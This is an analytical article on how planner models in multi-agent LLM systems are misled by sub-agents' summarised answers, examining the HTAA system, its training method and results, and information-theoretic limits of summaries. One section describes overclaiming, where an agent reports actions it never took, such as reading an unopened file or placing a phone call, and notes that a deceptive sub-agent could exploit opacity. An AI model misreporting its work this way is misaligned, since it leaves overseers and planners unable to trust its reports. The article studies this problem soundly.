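# Coordination inconsistency between a planner and opaque sub-agents: how aggregated responses mislead the planner

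## What a planner sees when it delegates work

Coordination inconsistency is a mismatch between what one AI model assumes about work it delegated and what the model that did the work did or found. It arises in systems that divide a task among several models. The top-level model, the planner, splits the task, assigns the parts and decides what to do next from the answers it receives. A sub-agent carries out one part, sometimes with software tools, and returns a short answer. The planner normally sees that answer without the material behind it. *HTAA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) named this difficulty the "coordination consistency problem".

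Such systems are in everyday use. Coding assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI can start sub-agents to search files or run tests, and Anthropic's research feature uses several at once to search the web.

### Agents, tools and context

A large language model (LLM) by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the program offers the model, such as a web search or a file reader.

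*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes the loop in its framework for building agents. The program sends the user's message to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its inputs, the program runs the tool and sends the result back. The model then replies again and may make another call. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call or when the program reaches a set number of rounds. The raw output is what a tool returns, before any model has summarised it. The surrounding software can keep an execution log, a record of calls and results that no model writes. An agent's own account of its work is separate from this log and can disagree with it.

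At each turn a model can use only what is in its context window, the limited span of text it reads before replying. Engineers measure this span in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Anthropic's agent software, the window holds the prompt, the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. The conversation includes raw tool outputs, so a long web page fetched at step three still takes up room at step thirty unless the software removes it.

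To the planner, a sub-agent looks like one more tool. Roman and Roman implement it that way, as a tool with a complete agent inside. A sub-agent that wraps a group of tools, so that the planner makes one call instead of several, is an agent tool. It condenses the tools' raw outputs into a single answer, called an aggregated response.

A planner and its sub-agent share little information. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, a sub-agent ordinarily starts with its own instructions and tool definitions but without the planner's conversation. The planner passes it only a written prompt, which must include any file paths or earlier decisions the sub-agent needs. When the sub-agent finishes, "only its final message returns to the parent". The planner may summarise that message again in its reply to the user, who is then two summaries away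 from the raw outputs.

A sub-agent is opaque when the planner cannot inspect its intermediate steps and raw outputs. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) includes this opacity in its definition of a delegated system, in which sub-agents work from local context and their own information, and the principal observes and combines their outputs. People may still be able to inspect a sub-agent's work when the planner cannot. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can open and read each sub-agent's thread. The evidence often still exists in the system but isn't in the planner's context when the planner decides.

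### Why designers hide the detail

Planners delegate mainly to keep their own context short. Models recall information less accurately as their context grows, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the models' architecture, in which every token can attend to every other. This creates *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, and the model captures these relationships less well as their number grows. Training data also contributes, because it contains more short sequences than long ones. OpenAI describes a related problem, context pollution, in which test logs and error traces obscure the requirements the planner is supposed to follow. Delegating work to sub-agents keeps that material out of the planner's context. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

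Hiding detail also leaves the planner with fewer choices to make. A planner with a flat list of hundreds of tools has to pick the right one at every step, often from several that do nearly the same thing, and an early mistake affects later steps. With agent tools, the planner can ask for a finished piece of work and let the sub-agent decide the order of the calls.

Delegation can also save time. In the system that Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes, a lead agent starts three to five sub-agents at once, and each uses several tools in parallel. This parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. On Anthropic's internal test, the multi-agent version, built on its mid-2025 models, outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The article also gives an early example of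 the narrow channel from lead agent to sub-agents causing trouble. The lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, and one sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Designers made this trade-off long before language models. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a maze-solving program built from layers of managers, each of which learned to set tasks for the level below and reward it for completing them. Under a principle called information hiding, a manager had access to the state of the maze only in as much detail as its own choices required, and did not see how the level below carried out a command. It still needed to know what counted as completing a task and what the task had cost. Dayan and Hinton conceded that the future course of the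 maze run depended on finer details than the upper levels had, which "can render the problem insoluble". Ten years later, *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird) examined agents that split tasks into subtasks and stored assumptions as they worked. In one example, a simulated pilot counts the nearby aircraft, finds more enemies than friends and chooses a defensive attack. An enemy plane then flees, making the numbers equal, but the old count stays in memory and the pilot continues with a tactic that its own rules no longer support. Wray and Laird wanted the architecture to remove such stale assumptions automatically, because programmers could not be relied on to foresee every case. A language-model planner is in some ways worse off than a feudal manager. The manager regained control only when the state of the maze had changed at its own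 level, which gave it a signal that did not depend on a subordinate's description, whereas the planner often has only the description.

### Is the shop still open?

Suppose a planner maintains the listings in a map application and has to decide whether to keep the entry for a small shop. Huang and colleagues describe a ride-hailing company whose staff did this kind of work, checking places with map applications, web searches, online reviews and phone calls.

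The planner asks a sub-agent whether the shop is still open, and the sub-agent makes four tool calls. A map service lists the shop as open but doesn't date the listing. The shop's website gives opening hours, but its latest notice is two years old. Most of the reviews are unremarkable, but the newest, from five weeks ago, complains of a locked door at midday. The phone rings and nobody answers. The sub-agent weighs two signs in favour, one against and one that could go either way, and returns "The shop appears open." The planner keeps the entry and moves on to the next shop.

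As a best guess the answer is defensible, and it may well be right. But the planner can no longer tell:

- how many sources the sub-agent consulted, or whether it tried the phone at all;
- whether the sources agreed (the word "appears" is the only trace of the conflict, and models use that word in cases with no conflict too);
- how old each piece of evidence was, so that a locked door last month cannot outweigh opening hours from two years ago;
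- whether the map service copied its listing from the website, in which case the two signs in favour are really one;
- whether "open" means open for business today or merely not shut down for good.

Four sources in full agreement could have produced the same four words. In that case the planner should keep the entry, but on the actual evidence it should perhaps try the phone again in the morning. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for when such ambiguity does harm. An agent can always act validly only if some single action is acceptable in every situation that its context leaves possible. The planner could meet that condition by ordering a second phone call for every shop, but this would add back much of the work that delegation was meant to save. If that is too much work, and no other action suits both situations, no amount of reasoning guarantees the right choice.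 Heng shows that when *k* situations look alike and have no acceptable action in common, the best randomized strategy can guarantee success with probability 1/*k*, which is one half for two situations. A planner that knew most such answers rested on solid agreement would do better than that on average. It would still be wrong about this shop, and a more capable model would have only the same four words to work from.

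### Four gaps between planner and sub-agent

The missing evidence about the shop is one of four kinds of mismatch, and fixing one may not fix the others. All four can arise from an ordinary error or a sensible-looking abbreviation, without any intent to deceive, though a sub-agent that wanted to mislead the planner could exploit the same opacity.

A sub-agent can do its work and report it accurately, yet leave out something the planner's decision depends on. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, distinguish tool calls, which can bring new information into a system, from messages between agents, which can only pass on what is already there, possibly with losses. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which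 type arrived. If each type is equally likely and the two are independent, each agent can truthfully report only a 50% chance that they match. Even together, these reports don't help the planner determine whether the connectors match, but naming the two connectors would have settled the question. Chu and Shen treat this separately from the case in which the receiving model gets the deciding fact but fails to use it.

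**Work claimed but not done.** Suppose the sub-agent had written "open, confirmed by phone" without ever placing a call. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting in the final response an action, or a degree of completion, that the evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. Its standard example is an agent claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition "requires no inference about intent", and it does not depend on the result either, so the report of the phone call would be false even if the shop were open. Asking the sub-agent for a longer report does not solve the problem, because the extra sentences come from the same source, but the execution log can expose the false claim.

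A planner and a sub-agent can have the same evidence and still disagree about what it shows. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a box-pushing puzzle in which a planner sets goals and a second model makes the moves. The second model misreads one box's position as a column farther right than it is. It pushes right twice and jams the puzzle, when the correct sequence was right and then up. Each model's decision made sense given its own reading of the board. In the shop case, the sub-agent might take the complaint about the locked door to describe a lunch break and forward it word for word, while the planner might read it as a sign of closure. No information is lost between them, so access to the raw output would not by itself resolve the disagreement.

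When a planner combines reports from several sub-agents, the answers can each be reasonable but contradict each other. Suppose one sub-agent uses a shop's website and a map to estimate a 70% chance that the shop is trading, while another uses street photographs to estimate a 50% chance that the premises are empty. Each figure could be a fair reading of the evidence behind it, but a shop cannot trade from empty premises, so the two chances should total no more than 100%, and they total 120%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems with this fault, in which every component obeys the rules of probability but the assembled answer breaks them. A planner that checked each report separately would find nothing wrong. To notice the contradiction, it has to know that the two questions constrain each other, and neither sub-agent had any reason to mention that because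 each saw only its own question.

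## The HTAA system: training a planner around fixed agent tools

Huang and colleagues, who named the coordination consistency problem, also built a system meant to solve it without changing the sub-agents. The system, HTAA (Hybrid Toolset Agentization & Adaptation), puts groups of tools behind agent tools and then trains only the planner to work with them. It came out in April 2026, and DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company where several of the researchers work, uses a version of it for tens of thousands of verification tasks a day. The trained planner gets far more of its tasks right than the untrained one, but it is much harder to tell whether it does so by coordinating better with its sub-agents.

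### The job

A point of interest (POI) is a place on a map, such as a shop or station. Checking a POI takes about ten tools on average. To automate the checks, Huang and colleagues studied how the company's staff worked and turned each recurring step into a tool that a model can call. This gave them more than fifteen tools. Their dataset, InfoVerify, pairs real verification tasks with outcomes that people had confirmed. The tasks fall into five categories: wrong details, out-of-date information, missing information, signs of abnormal user behaviour, and places that have moved.

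A flat planner calls every tool itself, so it has to choose each of those ten calls and read each raw output. With agent tools, the planner makes fewer calls but doesn't see the raw outputs.

### From tools to agent tools

Huang and colleagues call the first half of their method toolset agentization. A language model gives each tool *t* in the full set *T* a utility score *s*(*t*), and the system selects every tool that scores above a threshold τ:

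*T*_sel = { *t* ∈ *T* : *s*(*t*) > τ }

Tools score high if they are central to the task, if planners call them often, or if planners tend to get them wrong. The rest remain basic tools that the planner calls directly. Wrapping a model around a simple, deterministic tool adds little and would make it slower and less predictable.

People then sort tools with similar functions into groups *G*₁ to *G*_K, and each group becomes one agent tool:

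*a*_k(*x*) = Agg({ *t*(*x*) | *t* ∈ *G*_k })

Here *x* is the planner's request, *t*(*x*) is the raw output of one tool, and Agg is the step that merges and summarises the outputs. In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran the tools and merged their outputs. The planner can choose from the hybrid toolset, which consists of the basic tools and the agent tools.

The formula simplifies the system by giving every tool in the group the same request, whereas a real agent tool decides the order of its calls and can use one result in making the next. The bigger simplification is Agg, which takes a set of outputs and returns a text. The definition places no condition on that text, so "The shop appears open" is a valid value of Agg for the shop whose phone nobody answered.

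The selection rule makes this more serious because it tends to hide the tools that matter most to the task. Huang and colleagues defend the grouping by arguing that similar tools give largely overlapping outputs, which differ mainly in emphasis. That is probably true of most map entries, but when a shop has just closed or moved, some sources reflect the change and others don't, so the outputs disagree on the very entries that need correcting. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that wrapping tools this way can reduce access to fine-grained intermediate information.

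### Trajectories built backward from the answer

The second half of the method, Asymmetric Planner Adaptation, is meant to close the coordination gap. It is asymmetric because it trains only the planner and keeps the agent tools fixed.

The company had questions and verified answers, but no records of a model working well from one to the other. The usual way to get such records is to let a model attempt each task and keep the attempts that end in the right answer. Each attempt is a trajectory τ, a list of calls and results (*c*₁, *r*₁, …, *c*_T, *r*_T), sampled from π(· | *q*). Here *q* is the question and π is the model's policy, its probabilities for each possible next step. (Huang and colleagues also use τ for the threshold.) On InfoVerify this would waste most of the attempts, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that built the trajectories, solved only 22% of the tasks with flat tools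 and 35% with agent tools when it had to find the answers itself. The surviving attempts would also lean towards the easier tasks.

Huang and colleagues gave the model the answer, a method they call backward reconstruction. The model sees both the question *q* and the verified label *y*, samples from π(· | *q*, *y*), and has to verify or justify the label. If the label for a shop is "closed", the model works out which tools would support that and in what order to call them. The system then runs the tools and records what they return. Working from a known label is much easier than solving the task, so far more attempts are usable.

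Reasoning written this way reads like a justification of a known answer, and a planner trained on it would learn to justify answers it hasn't reached. The next step, forward refinement, is meant to prevent this. A teacher model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrites the reasoning and final answer as if the solver had started from the question alone. It is told to leave every call and result unchanged. Huang and colleagues argue that the recorded calls already work, so changing them would only add noise.

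The planner, an open model with eight billion parameters called Qwen3-8B, then learns by supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten trajectories. Huang and colleagues call this step "hybrid policy optimization", but they describe only imitation. They trained on 5,075 of the 5,342 trajectories and kept 269 for validation. Training took five passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 200 updates, on one machine with eight GPUs. This is a small training job by current standards, which is part of the appeal of training only the planner.

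### Why the agent tools stay frozen

Huang and colleagues justify freezing the tools on the grounds that this keeps the planner's environment stationary. To the planner, the toolset is an environment *E* that answers each call *c*_t with a result *r*_t drawn from a distribution *P*(*r*_t | *c*_t, *E*). If the tools don't change, that distribution stays the same throughout training, so whatever the planner learns about it remains true. Suppose the planner learns that one agent tool tends to report shops as open on thin evidence. If the agent tool were learning too, it might have stopped doing this by the time the planner had adjusted. The planner would then be discounting good answers, and such mismatches can continue for a long time as the two models adapt to each other.

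Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes the same design for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good outcomes. Kimi Team froze the sub-agents and treated their answers as observations of the environment, for two reasons. One is instability, as with HTAA. The other is the difficulty of assigning credit. The final answer can be right even if some sub-agents did badly, or wrong even if some did well, so a reward for the whole team is a poor guide to which model should change. Zhang's survey of the field up to May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found no clearer public example of a trained planner than Kimi K2.5.

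The argument for freezing the agent tools applies less to HTAA itself. Supervised fine-tuning uses recorded trajectories, so the planner calls no tools while it trains, and changes in the tools could not affect it. Huang and colleagues also could not have trained GPT-5.2 alongside the planner in the ordinary way, because OpenAI keeps its parameters private. Freezing matters later, when the planner is in use, because the agent tools must still answer roughly as they did in the recordings.

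A stationary environment can still mislead the planner. Suppose an agent tool reports one in five closed shops as open, always in the same words it uses for shops that are open. The tool is stationary, and from enough examples the planner could learn its error rate, but it could not learn which reports are wrong.

The closest evidence from HTAA suggests that upgrading a sub-agent after the planner has been trained can help, even if the planner has had no chance to adjust to the change. Huang and colleagues kept a planner fixed and put larger and larger models behind the agent tools, from the Qwen3 family up to DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy rose with the size of the tool model, and a small planner with strong agent tools could match a larger planner.

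That experiment measured average accuracy as the agent tools got stronger, but an update can also change how a sub-agent reports. For example, the old agent tool might write "appears open" for almost any shop with a listing, while the new one reserves the phrase for shops with conflicting evidence. A planner that had learned to accept the phrase would now accept the worst cases, and nothing in its context would show the change. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mismatch in systems where one model plays both roles. When a developer trains the planner against an old copy of the model, then deploys the newly trained copy in both roles, the planner delegates to sub-agents it never practised with. Kimi Team deliberately switch from small sub-agents to larger ones, but their planner continues to train after the switch. HTAA's planner would need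 similar training when its agent tools change. Commercial suppliers retire their models, so DiDi will eventually have to replace GPT-5.2, and the recorded results will then describe a tool that no longer exists. The cautious course is to re-run a set of labelled tasks with the new model and rebuild the trajectories if accuracy drops.

Freezing the sub-agents may also reduce accuracy, at least under reinforcement learning. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores from training the planner and sub-agent together than from training the planner alone. When Wu and colleagues trained only the planner, the score on a web-research benchmark fell from 72.50% to 70.39%.

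### Accuracy, tokens and staff

Huang and colleagues tested each planner with flat tools and with agent tools on InfoVerify, and repeated the comparison for the untrained models on Extended BFCL. The original Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a common benchmark for tool calling, but none of its tasks needs more than five steps. The extended version has 200 synthetic tasks that take an average of 9.4 rounds of calls, in simulated settings such as file handling, vehicle control, trading and travel.

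| Planner | InfoVerify, flat | InfoVerify, agent tools | Extended BFCL, flat | Extended BFCL, agent tools | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.92% | 35.06% | 70.5% | 71.0% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.83% | 31.81% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 34.86% | 34.86% | 39.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.27% | 33.79% | 36.0% | 39.0% | 40.5% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 24.51% | 32.88% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
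| xLAM-2-8B-FC | 20.70% | 20.55% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.68% | 53.88% | not tested | not tested | not given |

ToolACE and xLAM are small models already specialised for calling tools. Huang and colleagues suggest that xLAM's fall on InfoVerify comes from its training on simulated tools, but the fall is only one task, so it hardly needs explaining.

On InfoVerify, agent tools alone made a large difference to two of the six untrained planners, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ToolACE. Surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with flat tools did worse than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. This may be because the verified labels follow the company's own rules about what counts as outdated or relocated, and general ability doesn't help much with rules a model has never seen. Huang and colleagues don't give a score for guessing, so it is hard to judge how good 50% is.

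The gains on Extended BFCL are mostly small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gained half a percentage point, or one task out of 200, while ToolACE gained twenty tasks. This test did not include the trained planner, so all the evidence that planner training helps comes from one company's private dataset.

The token savings are clearer. Tokens per task fell from 18,357 to 9,073 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 7,087 to 4,215 for Qwen3-8B. Trajectories also got shorter. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the totals include the tokens GPT-5.2 used inside the agent tools. If they don't, the planner's savings may not extend to the whole system.

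In deployment, the system first decides whether two map entries describe the same place. If they do, it checks whether the place exists and then keeps, updates, removes or replaces the entry. It handled 84.5% of the tasks automatically, against 30% for an earlier rule-based system, and the company needed 18.75% of its original staff for the work, which would fit a team of sixteen cut to three. But the automation rate counts every task that no person had to handle, whether or not the system handled it correctly, so a planner that accepted every aggregated response would also have a high rate. Huang and colleagues give no accuracy for the deployed version.

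### How many tasks were in the test?

Huang and colleagues describe InfoVerify as 700-odd tasks, split nine to one between training and testing, which should leave about 70 for the test. The reported percentages don't fit a test of that size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.07% in the first category, which is 20 out of 153. The same calculation gives 151, 100, 103 and 150 tasks for the other categories, and 657 in all. For Claude with agent tools, the figures fit 656, so one task may have failed to run. Every average in the InfoVerify results agrees with these counts.

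657 is exactly 90% of 730. One worrying possibility is that somebody scored the models on the training portion. The untrained models' scores would still be valid, but the trained planner would have already trained on the test tasks, so some of its gain would come from memorization. However, a model that had gone through the answers five times should probably reproduce more than 54% of them.

A more innocent explanation is that the 700-odd tasks are roughly the test set, and the training trajectories come from a separate, larger pool. The published algorithm draws one trajectory per labelled task, so 5,342 trajectories would require about that many tasks. Adding the 657 test tasks gives 5,999, and the test share is then 11%, close to the one tenth that Huang and colleagues describe. I find no way to decide between the two from outside, 

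because the dataset is private.

Even with the larger count of 657 tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues ran each configuration once and give no error bars. Chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of just under two percentage points. The trained planner's improvement over the untrained one and Claude's improvement with agent tools are both far larger than that. The 1.52 points that agent tools added to the untrained Qwen3-8B are smaller than one standard error.

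### How much of the gain is coordination?

Huang and colleagues attribute the trained planner's results to "improved coordination between the planner and agent tools". The four Qwen3-8B scores allow a rough check. Before training, the planner solved 212 tasks with flat tools and 222 with agent tools. After training, it solved 333 and 354. The full system therefore solved 142 more tasks than the untrained planner with flat tools, and training with flat tools accounts for 121 of these. In that setting the planner reads the raw outputs directly, so training can't have closed a coordination gap between it and agent tools. More likely, the planner learned which sources to consult and how the company's staff turn evidence into a verdict.

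If training had also taught the planner to handle aggregated responses, it should have helped more with agent tools than without them. The gain was 132 tasks with agent tools and 121 without. Only this difference of 11 tasks, 1.7% of the test, points to coordination in particular, and it could plausibly disappear in a second run.

Another possible explanation for the gains from agent tools is that GPT-5.2 is probably a stronger model than any of the planners. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 delegates a bundle of searches to it, a stronger model may be weighing the evidence, which alone could raise accuracy. The experiment with larger tool models is consistent with this explanation. Putting the same model in both roles, or giving GPT-5.2 the flat tools and testing it alone, would separate the two effects.

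One result in the category scores, however, suggests that hiding the evidence may also do harm. With agent tools, most of the seven planners did better on wrong details, missing information, abnormal behaviour and relocated places, but five did worse on out-of-date information. These five included the trained planner, which fell from 80 correct to 78 out of 151. The age of each source matters most in this category, and dates are easy to drop from a summary. This is weak evidence at most, because the five planners each got only one to six fewer tasks right, and ToolACE gained 24 in the same category.

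Huang and colleagues never measure coordination inconsistency directly. Final accuracy is not a reliable substitute, because a planner can misunderstand its sub-agent and still give the right answer, or understand it perfectly and give the wrong one. They could have measured the inconsistency by comparing each aggregated response with the raw outputs in the execution log, counting the responses that misstated or omitted something decisive, and checking how often the planner accepted those responses before and after training.

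### Can known answers teach a planner to doubt?

To work well with opaque sub-agents, a planner must recognise a doubtful response and act on it, for example by calling another tool. It may not be able to learn this from trajectories built by a model that could see the answer.

Suppose the agent tool returns "The shop appears open" for two shops, one open and one closed. The model that builds the trajectories has the correct labels, so it can accept the response for the open shop and finish. For the closed shop, it has a reason to keep checking and may place another phone call. The planner later receives both trajectories without the labels, so nothing in its context explains why the same response is accepted in one and checked further in the other.

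Imitation turns this into an average. Write *h* for the calls and results so far. A planner that copies the trajectories perfectly will choose its next call *c* with probability

*p*(*c* | *q*, *h*) = Σ_y *p*(*y* | *q*, *h*) · π(*c* | *q*, *h*, *y*)

The planner behaves as if it first guesses an answer, in proportion to how likely that answer looks, and then looks for support for the guess. If 80% of the shops with this response are open, it will accept the response about 80% of the time. This kind of learned caution may account for part of HTAA's gain. But to find out whether a shop is open, the planner should choose the call that best separates the two possibilities, and a model that already has the answer has little need to demonstrate such calls.

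The training data could cause another problem. If the second phone call appears mostly in trajectories for closed shops, the planner can learn to treat the call itself as evidence that the shop is closed. At run time the planner chooses its calls without knowing the answer, so a second call is no evidence of a closed shop. The planner may still call twice, learn nothing new and conclude that the shop is closed because it called twice. Huang and colleagues did not test for this.

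Forward refinement addresses only part of the problem. The teacher can remove phrases that give away the answer and add a sentence of doubt, but it can't add a second phone call because the calls and results must stay as they are. If the original model dismissed a wrong response because it already knew it was wrong, the teacher has to find another reason for the dismissal. The planner can learn from a good reason, such as a visible conflict between two sources, and InfoVerify includes tasks with conflicting information. But if the response looks like any other, the teacher can only invent a reason. Huang and colleagues didn't test the method without forward refinement, so the effect of this step is unknown.

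Work on mathematics gives some idea of the danger. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model solve 100 problems with and without access to a full solution. The model used ten words that tend to mark uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", a total of 182.5 times per response without the solution and 8.8 times with it. They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. After training on the responses written without the solution, its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, fell slightly from 54.79% to 51.04%. After training on those written with the solution, it fell to 20.21%, even though those responses were also all correct.

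*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the effect of removing expressions of uncertainty more directly. Models were fine-tuned on 800 of their own correct traces with those expressions suppressed. Qwen3-8B-Base, a base-model relative of HTAA's planner, fell from 16.7% to 3.3% on AIME24, and a larger reasoning model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. The first drop is only from five problems to one, since AIME24 has thirty, but all five models tested got worse. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) also warns that copying a teacher with privileged information can push a student towards "oracle shortcuts", steps that work only for someone who has the answer.

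HTAA differs from these experiments in ways that should soften the effect. Its trajectory builder saw a short label, which reveals much less than a worked solution. When Kim and colleagues showed their model only the brief written solution, without the long reasoning behind it, the count of uncertain words recovered to 159.8. HTAA also rewrites its traces and trains on one narrow workflow. Kim and colleagues found that suppressing doubt can bring quick gains when training covers few kinds of task, but hurts performance on harder or unfamiliar ones. That would fit HTAA's large improvement on familiar work, but it leaves open how the planner would behave when an agent tool fails in a new way. The trained planner was not run on the Extended BFCL test, which could have given some indication.

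Other researchers deliberately put failures into the training data. *ReGRPO* (2026) notes that supervised tool-use trajectories rarely contain recovery steps, so a small mistake can grow because the model has no example of how to fix it. The method slightly alters a successful action, for example by using a wrong tool or argument, and runs the faulty call to get a real error. A teacher model then writes down what went wrong, the evidence for it and a plan for the repair. *PALADIN* (2025) describes a similar approach on a larger scale, with more than 50,000 trajectories in which a tool fails and GPT-5 supplies the recovery. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), the model sees the failed calls and the environment's response but learns to imitate only the corrections. It does better on the paper's error measure than a model trained on flawless expert trajectories.

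Most of these failures are easy to see, such as when a tool times out, returns an error message or finds no text in an image. But a false response such as "The shop appears open" has the same form as a true one. To train a planner to handle false aggregated responses, one could insert them into the trajectories at points where the raw outputs show the truth, and keep the extra calls that expose them. The agent tools could stay frozen, but the builder would have to work without the answer, since otherwise it would know which responses to distrust.

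## What is lost when evidence is passed on as a summary

Better training can help a planner use its sub-agents' answers, but it can't restore evidence that the answers leave out. Ao and colleagues work out the loss this causes. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, deals with agents that pass messages along a chain or network, and an October revision adds planners that can go back to the original records. Most of the mathematics assumes a final decision maker that never reasons badly. No such planner exists, but the assumption is useful because any loss must then come from the messages and not from how the planner reads them.

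### What an ideal planner could do

Suppose a planner has to choose an action *a*, and the right choice depends on an unknown fact *Y*, such as whether a shop is open. Write ℓ(*a*, *Y*) for the cost of the action and *H* for all the information the planner has. The Bayes risk is the lowest average cost that anyone could achieve with that information:

*V*(*H*; ℓ) = E[ min_a E[ ℓ(*a*, *Y*) | *H* ] ]

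Here E means an average. In each case, an ideal planner uses *H* to work out how likely each possibility is, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. The outer E averages over all the cases the planner might meet. Even an ideal planner gets some shops wrong, because sound evidence can still support the wrong conclusion.

A message *M* is a garbling of *H* if someone who had *H* could have produced *M* without learning anything more about *Y*. Every summary of the evidence is a garbling, and so is a word-for-word copy. The term doesn't imply falsehood. For example, "The shop appears open" can be true and still be a severe garbling of four tool outputs.

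Garbling can never lower the Bayes risk. A planner that had *H* could write the summary itself, ignore everything else and act on that, so having *H* is at least as good as having *M*. In Proposition 6 of the March version, Ao and colleagues extend this argument to a whole network of agents:

E[ ℓ(*A*, *Y*) ] ≥ *V*(*Z*; ℓ)

*A* is the network's final action, and *Z* is all the evidence that entered from outside, including every tool output. Any number of planners, critics and summarisers may come between *Z* and *A*, and some may act partly at random. A single ideal decision maker with all of *Z* could simulate each of them, including their randomness, and so choose each action with the same probability. Delegation by itself therefore gives the system no option that this decision maker lacks.

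The proposition holds only when both sides have the same evidence, which is rare in published comparisons. Anthropic's research system, for example, probably read pages that the single agent it outperformed never opened. Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, gives thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel sub-agents and adds that such systems often take longer overall. Ao and colleagues suspect that extra information explains many of the gains reported for multi-agent designs. They recommend comparing only designs that have the same outside evidence and the same limit on the size of the final message. HTAA's comparison of flat tools with agent tools doesn't meet these conditions, because the agent tools added a second model with its own knowledge.

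### The shop in numbers

A numerical version of the shop example shows where the loss arises. Suppose the sub-agent's sources can agree that the shop is open (evidence *a*), conflict (*b*), or point to closure (*c*). A wrong decision about the map entry carries a penalty of 1. The planner can order a phone check that always settles the question, for a penalty of 0.2.

| Evidence | How often | Chance the shop is open | With full evidence | Expected cost | With the summary | Expected cost |
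|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: sources agree it is open | 40% | 95% | keep | 0.05 | keep | 0.05 |
| *b*: sources conflict | 20% | 55% | phone | 0.20 | keep | 0.45 |
| *c*: sources point to closure | 40% | 5% | remove | 0.05 | remove | 0.05 |
| Average | | | | 0.08 | | 0.13 |

The sub-agent writes "appears open" both when its sources agree that a shop is open and when they conflict, and "appears closed" otherwise. Among the shops that "appear open", the share that are open is (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55) / 0.6, or 0.817. Keeping an entry therefore has an expected error cost of 0.183, which is less than the 0.2 cost of a phone check, so the planner never phones. Its average cost is 0.13, against 0.08 with the full evidence. The whole difference comes from the one shop in five whose sources conflict, because the planner accepts a 45% risk of error on those shops when it would have phoned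 if it had seen the conflict.

The planner has made no mistake here. Phoning about every shop that "appears open" would raise the average cost to 0.14. The sub-agent has also done as well as it can with two phrases. Grouping the conflicting cases with the closed ones would also give an average of 0.14, and grouping the agreeing cases with the closed ones would give 0.20. But adding a third phrase, "sources conflict", would lower the average to 0.08. Ao and colleagues prove more generally that when agents share the same evidence and there is a fixed limit on the final message, designing the whole network reduces to choosing what that message should distinguish. In the shop example, the missing distinction takes two words to express, but someone has to know in advance that it matters.

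The harm also depends on what else the planner can do. Without a phone, the planner would keep the entry whether the sources agreed or conflicted, so the summary would do no harm. If phone checks cost less than 0.05, the planner would phone about every shop, and the summary would again do no harm. The loss is greatest when a check costs about 0.18. A developer who tested the summary before giving the planner a phone would find nothing wrong with it, but the summary would cause errors once the phone was available.

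### Distorted beliefs

To measure the loss without fixing one list of prices, Ao and colleagues turn to the planner's beliefs. A scoring rule *s* charges a planner for the probabilities it states once the truth is known. The rule is proper if the planner can expect the lowest charge by stating what it actually believes. Write π_H for the probabilities that an ideal planner would state with the full evidence, and π_M for those it would state with only the message. Theorem 8 is then

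*V*(*M*; *s*) − *V*(*H*; *s*) = E[ *D*_s(π_H, π_M) ]

where *D*_s(π_H, π_M) is the extra charge to expect from stating π_M when π_H is right. The proof is short. Since the message comes entirely from the evidence, it adds nothing for a reader who already has the evidence, and the truth follows π_H whatever the message happens to be. The reader with full evidence states π_H and pays the minimum. The reader of the message states π_M and pays the minimum plus *D*_s. Averaging over all cases gives the theorem.

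With the logarithmic score, −log *q*(*Y*), the planner pays more the less probability *q* it gave to the truth. The loss is then

E[ KL(π_H ‖ π_M) ] = *I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*)

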